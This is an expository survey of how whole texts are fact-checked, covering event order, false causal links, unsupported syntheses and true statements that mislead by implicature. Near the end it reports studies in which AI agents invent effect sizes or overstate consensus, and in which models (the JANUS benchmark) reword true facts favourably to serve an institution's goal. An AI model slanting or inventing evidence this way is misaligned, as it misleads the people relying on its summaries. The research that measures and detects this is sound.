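Wang, Gao and colleagues studied whole articles rather than single claims. Their benchmark, ChronoFake, has 30,706 articles made from dated events in Wikipedia. About a third tell the events in order, a third use flashbacks, and a third assert a false order. One false article says that a post office in Ebor opened after it had closed and reopened, although it opened in 1868, closed in 1869 and reopened in 1910. At first their system, DelSA, accepted the article because it found only general passages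 about post offices in the region, which seemed to fit. During training it learned to prioritize evidence about the right event at the right time, and then rejected the article.

DelSA classified 89.2% of the ChronoFake articles correctly, compared with 81.9% for DRES, the best competing system. DRES uses only the article, without outside evidence. It should not be able to tell a false order from a true one unless the writing contains clues, such as dates that visibly contradict the story's order or a pattern typical of the model that wrote the false articles. DelSA may have benefited from the same clues. When Wang, Gao and colleagues trained it only on ordinary fake news, its accuracy on ChronoFake was 69.7%, hardly better than the roughly 68% it would get by calling every article true. This small difference suggests that the method mostly doesn't carry over to new material, although the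 researchers read the result as a sign that it does.

### Dates and calendars

Texts often date events by an age or an interval, so a checker has to calculate the dates. Language models can be bad at this in unusual cases. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026) tests them on problems such as finding the minute after 1:59 on the night the clocks go forward, which is 3:00. Models trained for the task answered 75% to 87% of the generated questions correctly, but only 37% to 45% of those in a separate set, HumanTime-500. In *SPAN* (2025), a test of converting dates between calendars, models of the GPT-4o generation averaged 34.5%.

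Checking the dates in most biographies and histories requires only subtracting one year from another. Once a model has extracted the dates, an ordinary program can do any of these calculations exactly, but it also needs the calendar for each date. Russia still used the Julian calendar in 1917, so the October Revolution began on 25 October by the Russian calendar and on 7 November by the British one. Britain issued the Balfour Declaration on 2 November. A program that compared 25 October with 2 November would put the revolution eight days before the declaration, but the revolution actually began five days after it.

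## False links between true claims

The October Revolution began five days after the Balfour Declaration. A history that puts them in the correct order is still wrong if it presents the declaration as the cause of the revolution. A checker can confirm the order from the two dates, but checking the cause requires evidence about how one event affected the other, which articles about each event separately may not contain.

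Xie and colleagues, who built LoReFact, sort links into four types. The table gives an example of each going wrong.

| Type | What the text asserts | Example | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | One claim is the reason for another | Mars rotates more slowly than Earth because it has less mass. | Mass does not directly determine how fast a planet rotates. |
| Condition | One claim holds if another does | If Earth's axis were not tilted, seasonal differences in temperature would disappear completely. | Earth's distance from the Sun would still vary a little. |
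| Time | One event came before, after or during another | Aagesen designed the footbridge at Vejle and then joined the state railways. | She had joined eight years earlier. |
| Contrast | One claim holds despite another | Although Mars is farther from the Sun than Earth, its year is longer. | Planets farther from the Sun have longer years, so nothing conflicts. |

Both claims in the first example are true. Mars has about a tenth of Earth's mass and takes about 40 minutes longer than Earth to turn once on its axis. But a planet's rotation depends largely on the angular momentum it acquired while forming, and its mass is a poor predictor of how fast it turns. Venus has about four-fifths of Earth's mass and takes 243 days to turn once.

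Conditional sentences need special care because they don't assert their parts. The sentence about Earth's axis doesn't claim that the axis is upright, so if a splitter extracted that as a claim, the text would be marked down for something it didn't state. Contrasts are the least clear-cut type. Some readers would call the sentence about the Martian year true but badly worded, since "although" only suggests that the longer year is surprising.

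### How Xie and colleagues made the texts

Xie and colleagues needed long texts with many links and a reliable label for each one. They chose 36 topics, from robotics to religion, and collected 30 questions on each, most of them asking how or why something happens. People wrote a few sample questions and GPT-4o generated the rest. For each of the 1,080 questions, GPT-4o then worked in three steps:

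1. It wrote ten true and ten false claims about the subject.
2. It joined some of these claims into at least two linked statements, each of which had to contain an error.
3. It wrote an answer of at least 500 words that included all the linked statements.

An error in LoReFact could be a false link between true claims or a false claim within the statement. An ordinary checker can catch a false claim, so LoReFact does not contain only cross-claim errors.

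Two annotators independently marked every linked statement in each text, including those that GPT-4o had added on its own, and recorded the type of link and whether it held. They agreed in 92% of cases, and a third annotator settled the rest. The annotators found 5,706 linked statements, about five per text, and judged 4,429 of the links false and 1,277 true. Causes made up 59% of the links, conditions 27%, time 8% and contrasts 6%.

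### Scoring the link as well as the claims

The checker that Xie and colleagues built, LoRe-Factcheck, decontextualises and filters whole sentences, then puts each remaining one through two checks. One is ordinary claim-by-claim checking, with three search results per atomic claim and GPT-4o as judge. The other concerns the link:

1. GPT-4o assigns the sentence to one of the four types or decides that it contains no link.
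2. If there is a link, the system writes a search query based on the sentence and the type of link, and retrieves the top three Google results.
3. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B each read the results and judge whether the link holds.
4. The majority decides.

Let $C(s)$ be the share of atomic claims in sentence $s$ that are true, and let $L(s)$ be 1 if the link holds and 0 if it does not. The sentence's score is

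$$\text{LoReFactScore}(s) = \begin{cases} C(s) & \text{if } s \text{ has no link} \\ \alpha\, C(s) + \beta\, L(s) & \text{if it has one} \end{cases}$$

with $\alpha + \beta = 1$. Xie and colleagues set both weights to 0.5, and the score of a text is the average over its sentences.

One of their examples is a sentence about bats. It states that bats use echolocation mainly at night because echolocation works by sending out sounds and interpreting the echoes. Both claims are true, but the way echolocation works doesn't explain why bats use it at night. SAFE splits the sentence into four overlapping claims and scores it 4/4. VeriScore and Factcheck-GPT each extract two claims and score it 2/2. LoRe-Factcheck also accepts both claims but rejects the link, so the score falls from 1.0 to

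$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.5$$

The single number doesn't show what went wrong, because a sentence with two false claims and an accepted link would also score 0.5. An editor therefore needs to see $C$ and $L$ separately. Averaging over sentences also makes the penalty small. In a text of 20 sentences, one false link lowers the score by 2.5 points out of 100, even if the whole argument depends on that link.

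The system processes one sentence at a time, so it can't check a conclusion in the last paragraph against reasons given in the first. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't verify longer chains of reasoning. Checking each text takes about 110 model calls and costs about $0.32.

### How good are the verdicts?

Xie and colleagues ran all four checkers on the LoReFact texts and on the 50 real statements from PolitiFact.

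| Checker | Score, LoReFact | Links noticed, LoReFact | Score, PolitiFact | Links noticed, PolitiFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 93.0 | 3% | 58.4 | 40% |
| VeriScore | 93.3 | 1% | 60.8 | 22% |
| Factcheck-GPT | 89.2 | 1% | 57.7 | 52% |
| LoRe-Factcheck | 59.2 | 80% | 40.5 | 94% |

The three standard checkers don't label links, so the shares of links they detected are estimates. Xie and colleagues compared the extracted claims with the linked statements, partly by hand, to see which links remained after the text was split into claims. The gap between these checkers and LoRe-Factcheck is so large that the uncertainty hardly matters. When Xie and colleagues removed the link check from LoRe-Factcheck, it detected only 1% of the links in LoReFact and its average score rose to 89.0, so its low score with the check comes from checking links and not from stricter checking of single claims.

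But a checker can detect a link and still give the wrong verdict on it. LoRe-Factcheck gave the right verdict on 73.7% of the links whose type it had identified. Because 4,429 of the 5,706 links are false, a program that always answered "false" would be right on 77.6% of the full set.

The two percentages cover different links, since the 73.7% leaves out about 1,215 that the checker missed or assigned to the wrong type. This omission is unlikely to explain why the checker scored below "always false". For "always false" to score no better than 73.7% on the remaining links, at least 92% of the omitted ones would have to be false, compared with 78% of the whole set.

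The committee's verdicts may still be useful, because it may recognise many true links, whereas a program that always answers "false" recognises none. Xie and colleagues give only a combined accuracy figure, and separate figures for true and false links would be needed to show whether it does. The committee did best on causes (77%), followed by conditions (70%), time (68%) and contrasts (65%). It wrongly accepted, for example, the sentence about Earth's axis, where the link is in the right direction but the word "completely" makes it false.

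The drop in the average score from 89 to 59 may partly reflect false alarms. Rejecting a link lowers a sentence's score by at most half, so a 30-point drop means the checker found links in at least about 60% of the sentences it scored. The texts average 819 words, and annotators found about five links in each. Unless a typical text has only about nine checkable sentences, the checker must also have reported links where the annotators found none. A lower score is not necessarily more accurate, since a checker that rejected every link would produce even lower scores.

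For PolitiFact, Xie and colleagues report only LoRe-Factcheck's score and the share of links it detected, so the results don't show how well it evaluates real links.

Preserving links when splitting a text into claims, as Magomere and colleagues do, takes less computation. Their splitter raised the accuracy (macro-F1) of the later verdicts to 71.8, from 69.8 with VeriScore's prompt. However, they tested it on biographies and answers to general questions, and it differs from VeriScore in other ways, so the gain may have little to do with links.

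### Evidence for a cause

A checker can sometimes find a sentence that confirms or denies a causal link, but more often has to connect cause and effect through intermediate steps. Si, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *CHECKWHY*, give the example of Roman silver coins, which became less pure because of military crises. The crises contributed to a financial crisis, and the state responded by issuing more coins, which meant less silver in each. Si and colleagues call such a chain an argument structure.

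Their dataset pairs each of 6,532 causal claims with three sets of evidence, giving 19,596 test items. One set leads from the cause to the stated effect, another leads from the same cause to the opposite effect, and the third is incomplete or mixed. For each item, a model must answer "supports", "refutes" or "not enough info". The right answer depends only on the evidence supplied, so a model that relied on its own knowledge of Rome would get some items wrong.

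GPT-4 answered 49.6% of the items correctly, where guessing would give 33%. BERT, a much smaller and older model that Si and colleagues trained on the dataset, reached 73.3%. On items with only two possible answers, both models judged causes more accurately when given the argument structure, which shows how the pieces of evidence fit together. GPT-4 rose from 62.5% to 72.8% and BERT from 76.9% to 88.0%. GPT-4 is long out of date, and BERT may have benefited from learning how the generated evidence for each answer is typically worded.

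How Si and colleagues made the dataset may be more instructive than the scores. GPT-4 wrote the evidence, including the chains that lead to the opposite effect, and 6,638 sets of this opposing evidence passed human editing and filtering, which required, among other things, that the chain be logically coherent. A language model can thus write a convincing path from one cause to either of two opposite effects, so a plausible mechanism is very weak evidence for a causal claim. A checker needs evidence that each step took place, which for Rome means evidence about Roman finances and minting at the time.

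*Medical Causal Hypothesis Verification with Large Language Models* (2026) tests models on 17 causal hypotheses, 11 of which the evidence supports. Models judge whether each hypothesis is supported and, if they find that it is, must give the three strongest pieces of evidence from peer-reviewed papers. People then check whether the papers are real and relevant to the hypothesis, so a model that guessed the right verdict but cited irrelevant papers would fail this part of the test.

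### Conclusions that the sources do not support

A text can also assert a link between its evidence and its conclusion, with words such as "therefore" or "these studies show". A faulty synthesis draws a conclusion from several sources that do not support it, either individually or together.

A conclusion can be sound even if no single source states it, so a checker has to consider the sources together. Suppose that three articles each report that a different bridge by Tove Aagesen needed repairs within ten years. A text could correctly conclude that at least three of her bridges needed early repairs, but the articles wouldn't support the conclusion that all of them did. A checker that looks for one document supporting each claim would reject both conclusions. If it found a careless article making the broader claim, it would accept the wrong one.

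*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an error that lay only in the link between claims. Claude Sonnet 5 counted the documents in a collection that dealt with three topics at once. It found 29, while about 51 would be expected if the topics were spread independently. It concluded that the count "quantitatively" confirmed a published review's point that researchers had studied the three topics largely in isolation. But specialised terms cluster in different parts of any literature, so a count below the chance level is almost guaranteed and doesn't show that anyone neglected the combination. The benchmark still gave the answer 0.82, and 0.9 for matching the expected conclusion, a comparison that doesn't test whether the evidence supports that conclusion.

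Claims about agreement are especially easy to get wrong because they describe a whole body of literature. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) gave three AI tools the same 102 articles on the Spanish plume, a weather pattern associated with severe storms in western Europe. Two experts rated each tool's synthesis without knowing which tool had written it. Both experts rated every tool higher for accuracy than for insight.

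The tools had instructions not to call anything a consensus unless the articles demonstrated one. All three still described more agreement than the literature supports, and one wrote of "absolute consensus". In a separate task, the tools sorted the articles by how extensively they discuss the plume. Of the 84 articles that mention it only in passing, the tools classified between 40% and 79% as substantial discussions. A tool that makes this mistake will overstate how many researchers have studied a question, even if it quotes every article correctly.

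One synthesis also described the plume as a warm, moist layer, as several of the articles do. But the 1968 paper that first described the mechanism defined the plume as warm, dry air above a moist layer. A claim-by-claim checker could find support for the mistaken description in those articles. Rejecting it would require knowing that they depart from the original definition.

These findings come from one narrow subject and two reviewers, one of whom had led the human-written review used as the benchmark. *From Single to Multi* (2024), an older study of news articles and conversations, found a similar weakness. When five models were asked to summarise what several documents had in common, they included information that the documents did not share.

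### Testing conclusions against medical reviews

The largest recent test of synthesis is *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026). It tested AI agents on medical questions taken from Cochrane reviews, in which experts weigh all the relevant studies on a question and rate how certain the evidence is. The agents had to answer from other material on the web. To stop them from copying the experts' answer, a filter blocked the review itself and anything published after it.

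The scoring uses atomic claims. If a share $s$ of the claims in an agent's conclusion agrees with the review and a share $c$ contradicts it,

$$P = s\,(1 - c)$$

so a conclusion with ten claims, six supported and two contradicted, has a precision of $0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.48$. Jung and colleagues combine this with recall, the share of the review's own conclusions that the agent covered. The best agent in the main test, OpenAI's o3-deep-research, reached a combined score (F1) of 0.337. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol reached 0.411. The experts' own conclusions score 0.95 by the same method.

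These scores make the agents look somewhat worse than they are, because a true claim that the review doesn't mention counts as unsupported. Contradictions are clearer evidence of error, and with the filter on, 73% of o3-deep-research's conclusions contradicted the review at least once. Google's AI Overviews, which Jung and colleagues tested without the filter, did so in 56% of cases.

Jung and colleagues also read 20 records of how agents had reached their answers. They found synthesis errors in 18 and mistakes in finding or choosing sources in six. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) makes the same distinction in tests with science questions. It calls an error a "composition failure" when the right evidence was available but the model chose the wrong entity, merged competing ones or gave too vague an answer.

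In some of the synthesis failures, the agent reported effect sizes that appeared in none of the sources it had retrieved. These are false claims that a good checker could catch one at a time. In others, the agent presented "very uncertain" evidence as a finding that a treatment works, sometimes after it had retrieved the Cochrane review itself.

A conclusion can also be wrong even when the individual statements behind it are accurate. When o3-deep-research was asked about surgery for a type of bleeding in the brain, it wrote that large trials, including two it named, had found no statistically significant benefit from early open surgery. The Cochrane review concluded that surgery to remove the clot may improve patients' recovery and reduce deaths. The agent may have described the two trials correctly, but the review covers more than early open surgery. A checker that looked up those trials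 could therefore accept the statement, even though it would give the wrong answer to a patient who had asked about surgery in general.

Jung and colleagues could detect such errors with atomic claims because their knowledge source already contained an expert synthesis. For most questions, no such synthesis exists, so a checker has to find individual studies and combine them itself, which the agents did badly. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) points out that ordinary search finds papers on the same topic as a claim without indicating whether they support it, refute it or do neither.

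### Filtering claims along a dependency graph

Some methods keep track of which claims depend on which. Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, do this for mathematical reasoning, where a step may be true but useless without the steps before it. They call an answer coherently factual if every claim $y_i$ in it meets this condition:

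$$y_i \text{ is deducible from } (y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}),\; X \text{ and } C_{\text{true}}$$

Here $X$ is the question and $C_{\text{true}}$ is the background knowledge that the answer may take for granted.

In one example, a model has to find $p + q$, given that the points $(2, -5)$, $(p, -14)$, $(p+2, -17)$ and $(13, q)$ lie on a line.

| Step | Claim | Needs steps | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The slope is $-3/2$ | | Yes |
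| 2 | The slope is also $-9/(p-2)$ | | Yes |
| 3 | So $-3/2 = -9/(p-2)$ | 1, 2 | Yes |
| 4 | So $p = 8$ | 3 | Yes |
| 5 | The slope is also $(q+5)/11$ | | Yes |
| 6 | So $-3/2 = (q+5)/11$ | 1, 5 | Yes |
| 7 | So $q = -16.5$ | 6 | No, $q = -21.5$ |
| 8 | So $p + q = -8.5$ | 4, 7 | No, $p + q = -13.5$ |

An earlier filter by Mohri and Hashimoto, which scores each claim separately, removed step 2 along with the two wrong steps. Everything left was true, but step 3 now used an equation the reader had never seen.

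Rubin-Toles and colleagues prevent this with a dependency graph. The method has four stages:

1. GPT-4 splits the answer into claims, and GPT-4o draws an arrow from each claim to the claims that depend on it.
2. GPT-4 answers the question five more times. A claim that rarely reappears in these answers gets a high risk score.
3. The filter removes every claim whose risk is above a threshold, and then every claim that depends on a removed one. It can drop step 2 only if it also drops steps 3 and 4.
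4. To set the threshold, the researchers use answers that people have already labelled. For each answer, they find the level of risk at which the filter first lets through an error or a gap, and then choose a threshold strict enough for nearly all the answers.

The fourth stage is an application of conformal prediction, a statistical technique for turning uncertain scores into a guarantee. If a user accepts an error rate of $\alpha$ and new questions come from the same distribution as the labelled ones, then

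$$P(\text{the filtered answer is coherently factual}) \geq 1 - \alpha$$

The guarantee holds on average over many questions, so it gives no assurance about a particular answer. A filter could also satisfy it by deleting everything, so the share of claims it keeps matters just as much. On competition mathematics problems, the method made 90% of answers coherently factual while keeping close to 80% of the claims. But an answer can pass without solving the problem, and with $\alpha$ at 0.1, only 64% of the error-free answers contained the correct final result.

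The filtered answers were also a better starting point for a second attempt. When Rubin-Toles and colleagues had GPT complete answers that the graph-based filter had shortened at the strictest setting, its error rate fell from 28% to 10%. With answers from the filter that ignores dependencies, the rate fell only to 26%.

Later methods build on this idea. *Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning with Valid Factuality Control for Large Language Models* (2026) constructs the same kind of graph but combines the claims' scores into one learned estimate of risk for the whole graph. Mo, Tan and Zhang (2026), in *Though Language Models Err While They Strive*, check each step while the model is still writing. For example, if a step in a physics problem attributes work to a force that does none, the system returns to the last verified step and tries another continuation. Their system solved 50.1% of the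 problems in a physics benchmark, barely more than the 49.8% solved by DeepSeek-R1, a model that already reasons at length.

Mo and colleagues also object that the earlier method assumes access to the true dependencies, which may be unavailable in practice. Rubin-Toles and colleagues had a language model draw the graph, but the model struggled with long answers. It failed on the biographies from FActScore, where its graphs were "nonsensical" and contained cycles. The steps of a proof depend on earlier steps, but Aagesen's childhood in Odense and her job at the railways have no such order for a graph to show.

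Even a perfect graph would not expose the false link in the sentence about Mars. Coherent factuality requires every claim to have enough support, and a reference work on the planets supports both the lower mass and the slower rotation. Rubin-Toles and colleagues note that their definition accepts a non sequitur as long as it is consistent with the rest. To reject the sentence, the filter would have to treat the link as a separate claim and detect that nothing in the reference work implies it.

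## True statements that imply something false

The word "because" in the sentence about Mars asserts a false link. A sentence can also lead readers to a false link, or a false order of events, without any word that asserts it. Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026), in *Logical Soundness Is Not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*, give this example:

> John had a fight with Marilyn and decided to break up with her.

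Suppose John had made the decision a week before the fight. Most readers of the sentence will think the fight came first, and many will also think it led to the decision. But John fought with Marilyn and decided to break up with her, so claim-by-claim checking scores the sentence 2/2. Chan and colleagues call it misleading, although it is literally compatible with the facts. Whether it is also inaccurate depends on whether the text asserts the order of events.

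### What a text says and what it implies

An implicature is something a statement implies that is not part of its literal meaning. The philosopher H. P. Grice introduced the term. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to a party, and she answers, "I have to work." Alan will understand that she isn't going, although she hasn't said so. If she does have to work but plans to go anyway, she has misled him without lying.

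A common test for this kind of implicature is whether the speaker can cancel it without contradiction. "John had a fight with Marilyn and decided to break up with her, though not in that order" is odd but consistent. Replacing "and" with "and then" makes it contradictory. By this test, the order of events is part of the meaning of "and then" but only an implication of "and".

Philosophers disagree even about this simple case. Bianchi (2013), in *Implicating*, describes P. F. Strawson's view that the order of events is part of the meaning of "and". Strawson's example is a man who "went to bed and took off his trousers", which would wrongly describe someone who undressed first. On this view, the sentence about John is false. Grice held that "and" means only that both parts are true. *Conversational Implicature*, an encyclopedia article, illustrates his position with a couple who "fell in love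 and got married". According to Grice, that could be true even if they married first.

The word "therefore" makes it harder to separate what a text says from what it implies. Someone who calls the queen "English and therefore brave" implies that being English makes people brave. Grice counted this as implied, not said, although it comes from the meaning of "therefore" and the speaker cannot cancel it. A score that covered only what a text says in Grice's sense would ignore false uses of "therefore". Most people who want a narrow score would probably still include whatever the meaning of the words commits the author to.

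### Misleading on purpose

*Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) defines paltering as the active use of true statements to create a false impression. It differs from lying because the statements are true, and from a lie by omission because the speaker says something misleading instead of leaving a listener's mistake uncorrected. Paltering also requires intent, so a biographer who wrote the sentence about John carelessly would imply something false without paltering.

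Rogers and colleagues tested how well paltering works with 80 students, who each played the owner of land worth much more to a commercial developer than to a residential one. The buyer, who was working for the researchers, planned to develop it commercially. When the student asked about this, the buyer told the truth, lied, or paltered by answering, "We have only ever developed residential property before."

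| Buyer's answer | Sellers who believed the plan was commercial | Average lowest price they would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.6 million |
| Palter | 8% | $46.5 million |
| Lie | 3% | $45.2 million |

The small differences between the palter and the lie could be due to chance. Researchers have accused one of the paper's authors, Francesca Gino, of falsifying data in other papers, which Gino denies. In Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a record of who collected the data for this paper, three of the four other authors report that Gino helped collect data only for a survey of executives, and the fourth doesn't know. The accusations therefore give little reason to doubt the negotiation results.

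### Should a factuality score cover implicatures?

One view is that a score should cover only what a text states. Authors choose their words and can defend them against a source, but the inferences readers add vary from reader to reader. Grice's theory doesn't reliably predict which inferences a text invites. "Some athletes smoke" usually implies that not all of them do, and the standard explanation is that a speaker who knew that all did would have said so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the same reasoning would make the speaker deny that *several* athletes smoke, which hardly anyone would infer. Metaphors are even less definite. "Iraq was Bush's Vietnam" could mean that the United States lost the war or that its reasons for fighting were misguided.

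A judge would have to choose one reading of an implicature before checking it, and could choose a less charitable one for authors it disagrees with. FActScore assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, but for many implicatures, people could reasonably dispute what the claim is.

The opposing view is that a text is accurate only if an ordinary reader comes away with true beliefs. People read biographies and medical answers to find out what is true, and they act on what they then believe. The sellers who heard the palter would have accepted about $7 million less than those who heard the truth, even though the buyer's answer was literally true. Ignoring implicatures could also encourage paltering, because a model trained to maximise the score would not be penalised for misleading readers with true statements.

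Supporters of this view can add that what a text states also depends on how readers interpret it. Checking "he died in 1970" requires deciding whom a reader would take "he" to mean. D-FActScore already groups claims by the person a reader would take them to describe.

That grouping works partly because readers, like Chiang and Lee's annotators, rarely disagree about it. If they agreed as closely that the sentence about John implies that the fight happened first, checking the order of events would be no more arbitrary than checking what a pronoun refers to. If they were evenly split, there would be no "ordinary reader" whose beliefs the score could measure. The stronger position is therefore to include the implicatures that readers reliably draw and leave out the rest.

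### Why logic cannot detect a misleading claim

Some fact-checking systems translate a claim into logic and accept it if it follows from verified facts. Chan and colleagues argue that such systems systematically miss misleading claims, because people's inferences don't follow the rules of formal logic. Their examples start from one verified fact, that tariffs for France will go up 10% ($A$).

In the first case, the system has to check the claim "Tariffs for either France or some other European countries will go up 10%." If $A$ is true, then "$A$ or $B$" is true for any $B$:

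$$A \vdash A \lor B$$

The system therefore accepts the claim. But people who hear "$A$ or $B$" normally assume that both are possible, so they will think other countries may face higher tariffs, which the verified fact doesn't support.

The second claim is "If interest rates do not decrease, tariffs for France will go up 10%." In standard logic, a conditional is true whenever its second part is true:

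$$A \vdash B \to A$$

The system accepts this claim too, although interest rates have nothing to do with the tariffs. Readers will usually also infer that the tariffs will *not* go up if interest rates fall. Linguists call this inference conditional perfection.

The first case is more convincing. Many philosophers deny that "if" in English means the same as the arrow in standard logic, so a defender of logic could blame the second error on a bad translation. It is harder to blame the first error on a bad translation of "or".

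Kekatos and colleagues accept the objection as a real limit on formal methods, though they think it has less force for claims about arithmetic. They add that splitting a text can preserve the truth of its claims but lose its implicatures. This happens to the sentence about John, since neither "John had a fight with Marilyn" nor "John decided to break up with her" implies an order.

One of the three objections Chan and colleagues answer is that a system could combine logic with a second test. They reply that if a claim had to pass both tests, the system would reject reasonable inferences that aren't logically valid. For example, people rightly conclude from "it is possible that the Fed will raise interest rates" that the Fed may not raise them. If passing either test were enough, the system would still accept misleading claims that are logically sound.

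Another objection is that people who spread misinformation prefer simple assertions to "or" and "if" sentences. Chan and colleagues answer that a language model could learn to write whatever gets past a logical filter. The last suggestion is to show users the logical derivation and let them decide. Chan and colleagues doubt that many users would read it or notice what it leaves out. Users who asked a language model to read it for them would again depend on a model to recognise the implicature.

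### Checking what readers will infer

Chan and colleagues propose "claim expansion". A language model lists inferences that readers are likely to draw from a claim, including ones that aren't logically valid, and a logic system tests each of them. If the list is $q_1, \dots, q_n$ and $K$ is the set of verified facts, the claim's score is the share of inferences that follow from those facts:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[\,K \vdash q_i\,]$$

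For the sentence about John, the model might list the inferences "the fight came before the decision" and "the fight contributed to the decision". If the decision came first according to the verified facts, neither inference passes and the score is 0. If the model also lists "John and Marilyn were a couple" and the facts confirm it, the score rises to 1/3, although the sentence is just as misleading. The score depends on which inferences the model lists, much as factual precision depends on how a splitter divides a text.

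Chan and colleagues argue for this method but do not test it. They acknowledge that a model may invent irrelevant inferences and that social prejudices may influence the list, and they suggest discarding the model's low-confidence inferences or giving them less weight.

Requiring a text's implications to follow logically from a set of verified facts can penalize accurate statements. Suppose the verified facts include "it is possible that the Fed will raise interest rates", and a text repeats this verbatim. A good model will list the inference that the Fed may not raise them. That inference does not follow logically from the verified fact, so the text loses points for an accurate statement. A judge that tested inferences against ordinary evidence, as fact-checkers do, could avoid this.

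### Can models tell what readers will infer?

Claim expansion needs a model that can predict what readers will conclude. *RCMN* (Yi, August 2026) tested this ability in five models, using 2,216 public messages from 2019 to 2025 that professional fact-checkers had investigated. One message compares poverty rates under Donald Trump and Joe Biden. Its figures are correct, but it encourages readers to credit Trump's policies for the fall in poverty and blame Biden's for the rise, without giving enough weight to the pandemic and temporary relief programmes.

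Each model received the message and a short description of its context, but not the fact-checkers' evidence. It had to state what readers would probably conclude and choose how, if at all, the message misled them. The options were fabrication, wrong context, omission, misattribution, exaggeration, unsupported inference and "not misleading". The macro-F1 score in the table averages a model's performance over these seven options.

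| Model | Reader's conclusion fully matches the reference | How the message misleads (macro-F1) | "Not misleading" (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 97% | 0.520 | 0.393 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 93% | 0.333 | 0.031 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91% | 0.383 | 0.179 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 91% | 0.206 | 0.184 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84% | 0.170 | 0.052 |

The models were good at stating the conclusion that a message encourages but much worse at identifying what was wrong with it, partly because they lacked the evidence. A model can't detect an omission without information about what the author left out.

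The results show less about whether models can tell misleading messages from fair ones. Only 63 messages were labeled "not misleading", compared with 2,052 misleading ones, so a program that called every message misleading would have been correct on 97% of them. The low scores in the last column suggest that such a checker would handle fair messages badly. Many of the misleading messages also contained plain falsehoods, which an ordinary checker could catch.

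The percentages in the first column measure agreement with reference conclusions that a model drafted and human annotators checked and corrected, not agreement with actual readers. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the five models tested, extracted the evidence for this process, which may have helped its scores. Yi reports that 35% of the messages received a second check but not how often the annotators agreed, and acknowledges that readers may understand the same message differently.

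### Misleading summaries made from true facts

*JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, June 2026) tests whether models write misleading text, not whether they recognise it. The benchmark has 160 invented decisions in areas such as finance, health care and law. For each decision, a model receives six facts to treat as true, three in favour of a product or proposal and three against. The model then writes one neutral summary and another on behalf of an institution that wants, for example, more families to enrol in an insurance plan.

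The study covered 12 model setups, including GPT-5.4, DeepSeek v4 and smaller Llama and Qwen models. The institutional goal hardly changed which facts the summaries included. On average, they still contained 98.9% of the favourable facts and 98.5% of the unfavourable ones. But the chance that a favourable fact came before an unfavourable one rose by about 11 percentage points.

The wording also became more favourable. A judge model scored the wording of each fact as 1 if it favoured the institution's goal, 0 if it was neutral and −1 if it worked against the goal. The average rose by 0.20, equivalent to one fact in five changing from neutral to favourable wording. In the insurance example, an annual maximum of $8,900 in costs became "just $8,900", and a refusal to cover most care outside the plan's network became an "emergency safety net". A checker that looked up each fact would accept both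 descriptions. It could reject the added claim that the restriction keeps premiums low, because none of the six facts supports it.

When Giannouris and colleagues warned two small models in the prompt not to soften or amplify any fact, the shift in wording fell by nearly two-thirds. They did not test the warning on larger models.

Giannouris and colleagues also checked whether people found the summaries misleading. Two annotators read the 25 pairs of summaries with the highest distortion scores and the 25 with the lowest, without knowing which summary in each pair was written with the institutional goal. For each pair, they chose the summary that gave a more favourable impression than the facts justified, or neither. They chose the one written with the goal in 56% of judgments on the high-scoring pairs and 14% on the low-scoring ones. The score therefore measures something that people notice,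 but even for the most distorted pairs, the annotators chose that summary in little more than half of their judgments.

### How much would readers have to agree?

Before a score could include an implicature, researchers would need to show that readers draw it. They could give the sentence about John to people who don't know the facts and ask which came first, the fight or the decision, with "the text doesn't make it clear" as a third option. Asking whether the sentence is misleading would be a worse test, because people's answers depend on whose side they are on. In Rogers and colleagues' online version of the land sale, buyers who had been told to palter rated their own honesty at an average of 5.0 out of 7. Once the sellers learned the truth, they rated the same buyers' honesty at 2.8.

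None of these studies sets a threshold for agreement. A fair threshold would be the level of agreement that people reach on stated content, since a stricter one would exclude much of what factuality scores already count. Two annotators agreed on 92% of the linked statements in LoReFact, and on 74% to about 85% of single claims in Chiang and Lee's biographies.

Raw percentages can exaggerate agreement when nearly everyone gives the same answer to every question. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ expected by chance:

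$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Suppose two readers judge 100 sentences like the one about John, each answers "the first event came first" for 90 of them, and they agree on 90. They would agree on about 82 by chance, so $\kappa$ is only $(0.90 - 0.82)/(1 - 0.82) \approx 0.44$. When Giannouris and colleagues compared their judge model's verdicts on wording with human ones, agreement was lower (79%) but $\kappa$ was higher (0.685), because the sample had roughly equal numbers of each verdict.

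Testing a single sentence takes more than a few readers. If 18 out of 20 say that the fight came first, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all such readers who would say so is about 68% to 99%. With 90 out of 100, it narrows to about 82% to 95%. For political texts, the agreement should also hold among supporters of different parties, or the score would count one side's reading as the ordinary one.

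Readers would also have to agree on whether the evidence contradicts the implicature. In John's case, a dated message announcing his decision could settle the order of events. It is harder to determine whether the fight contributed to the decision, because a fight can strengthen a decision someone has already made.
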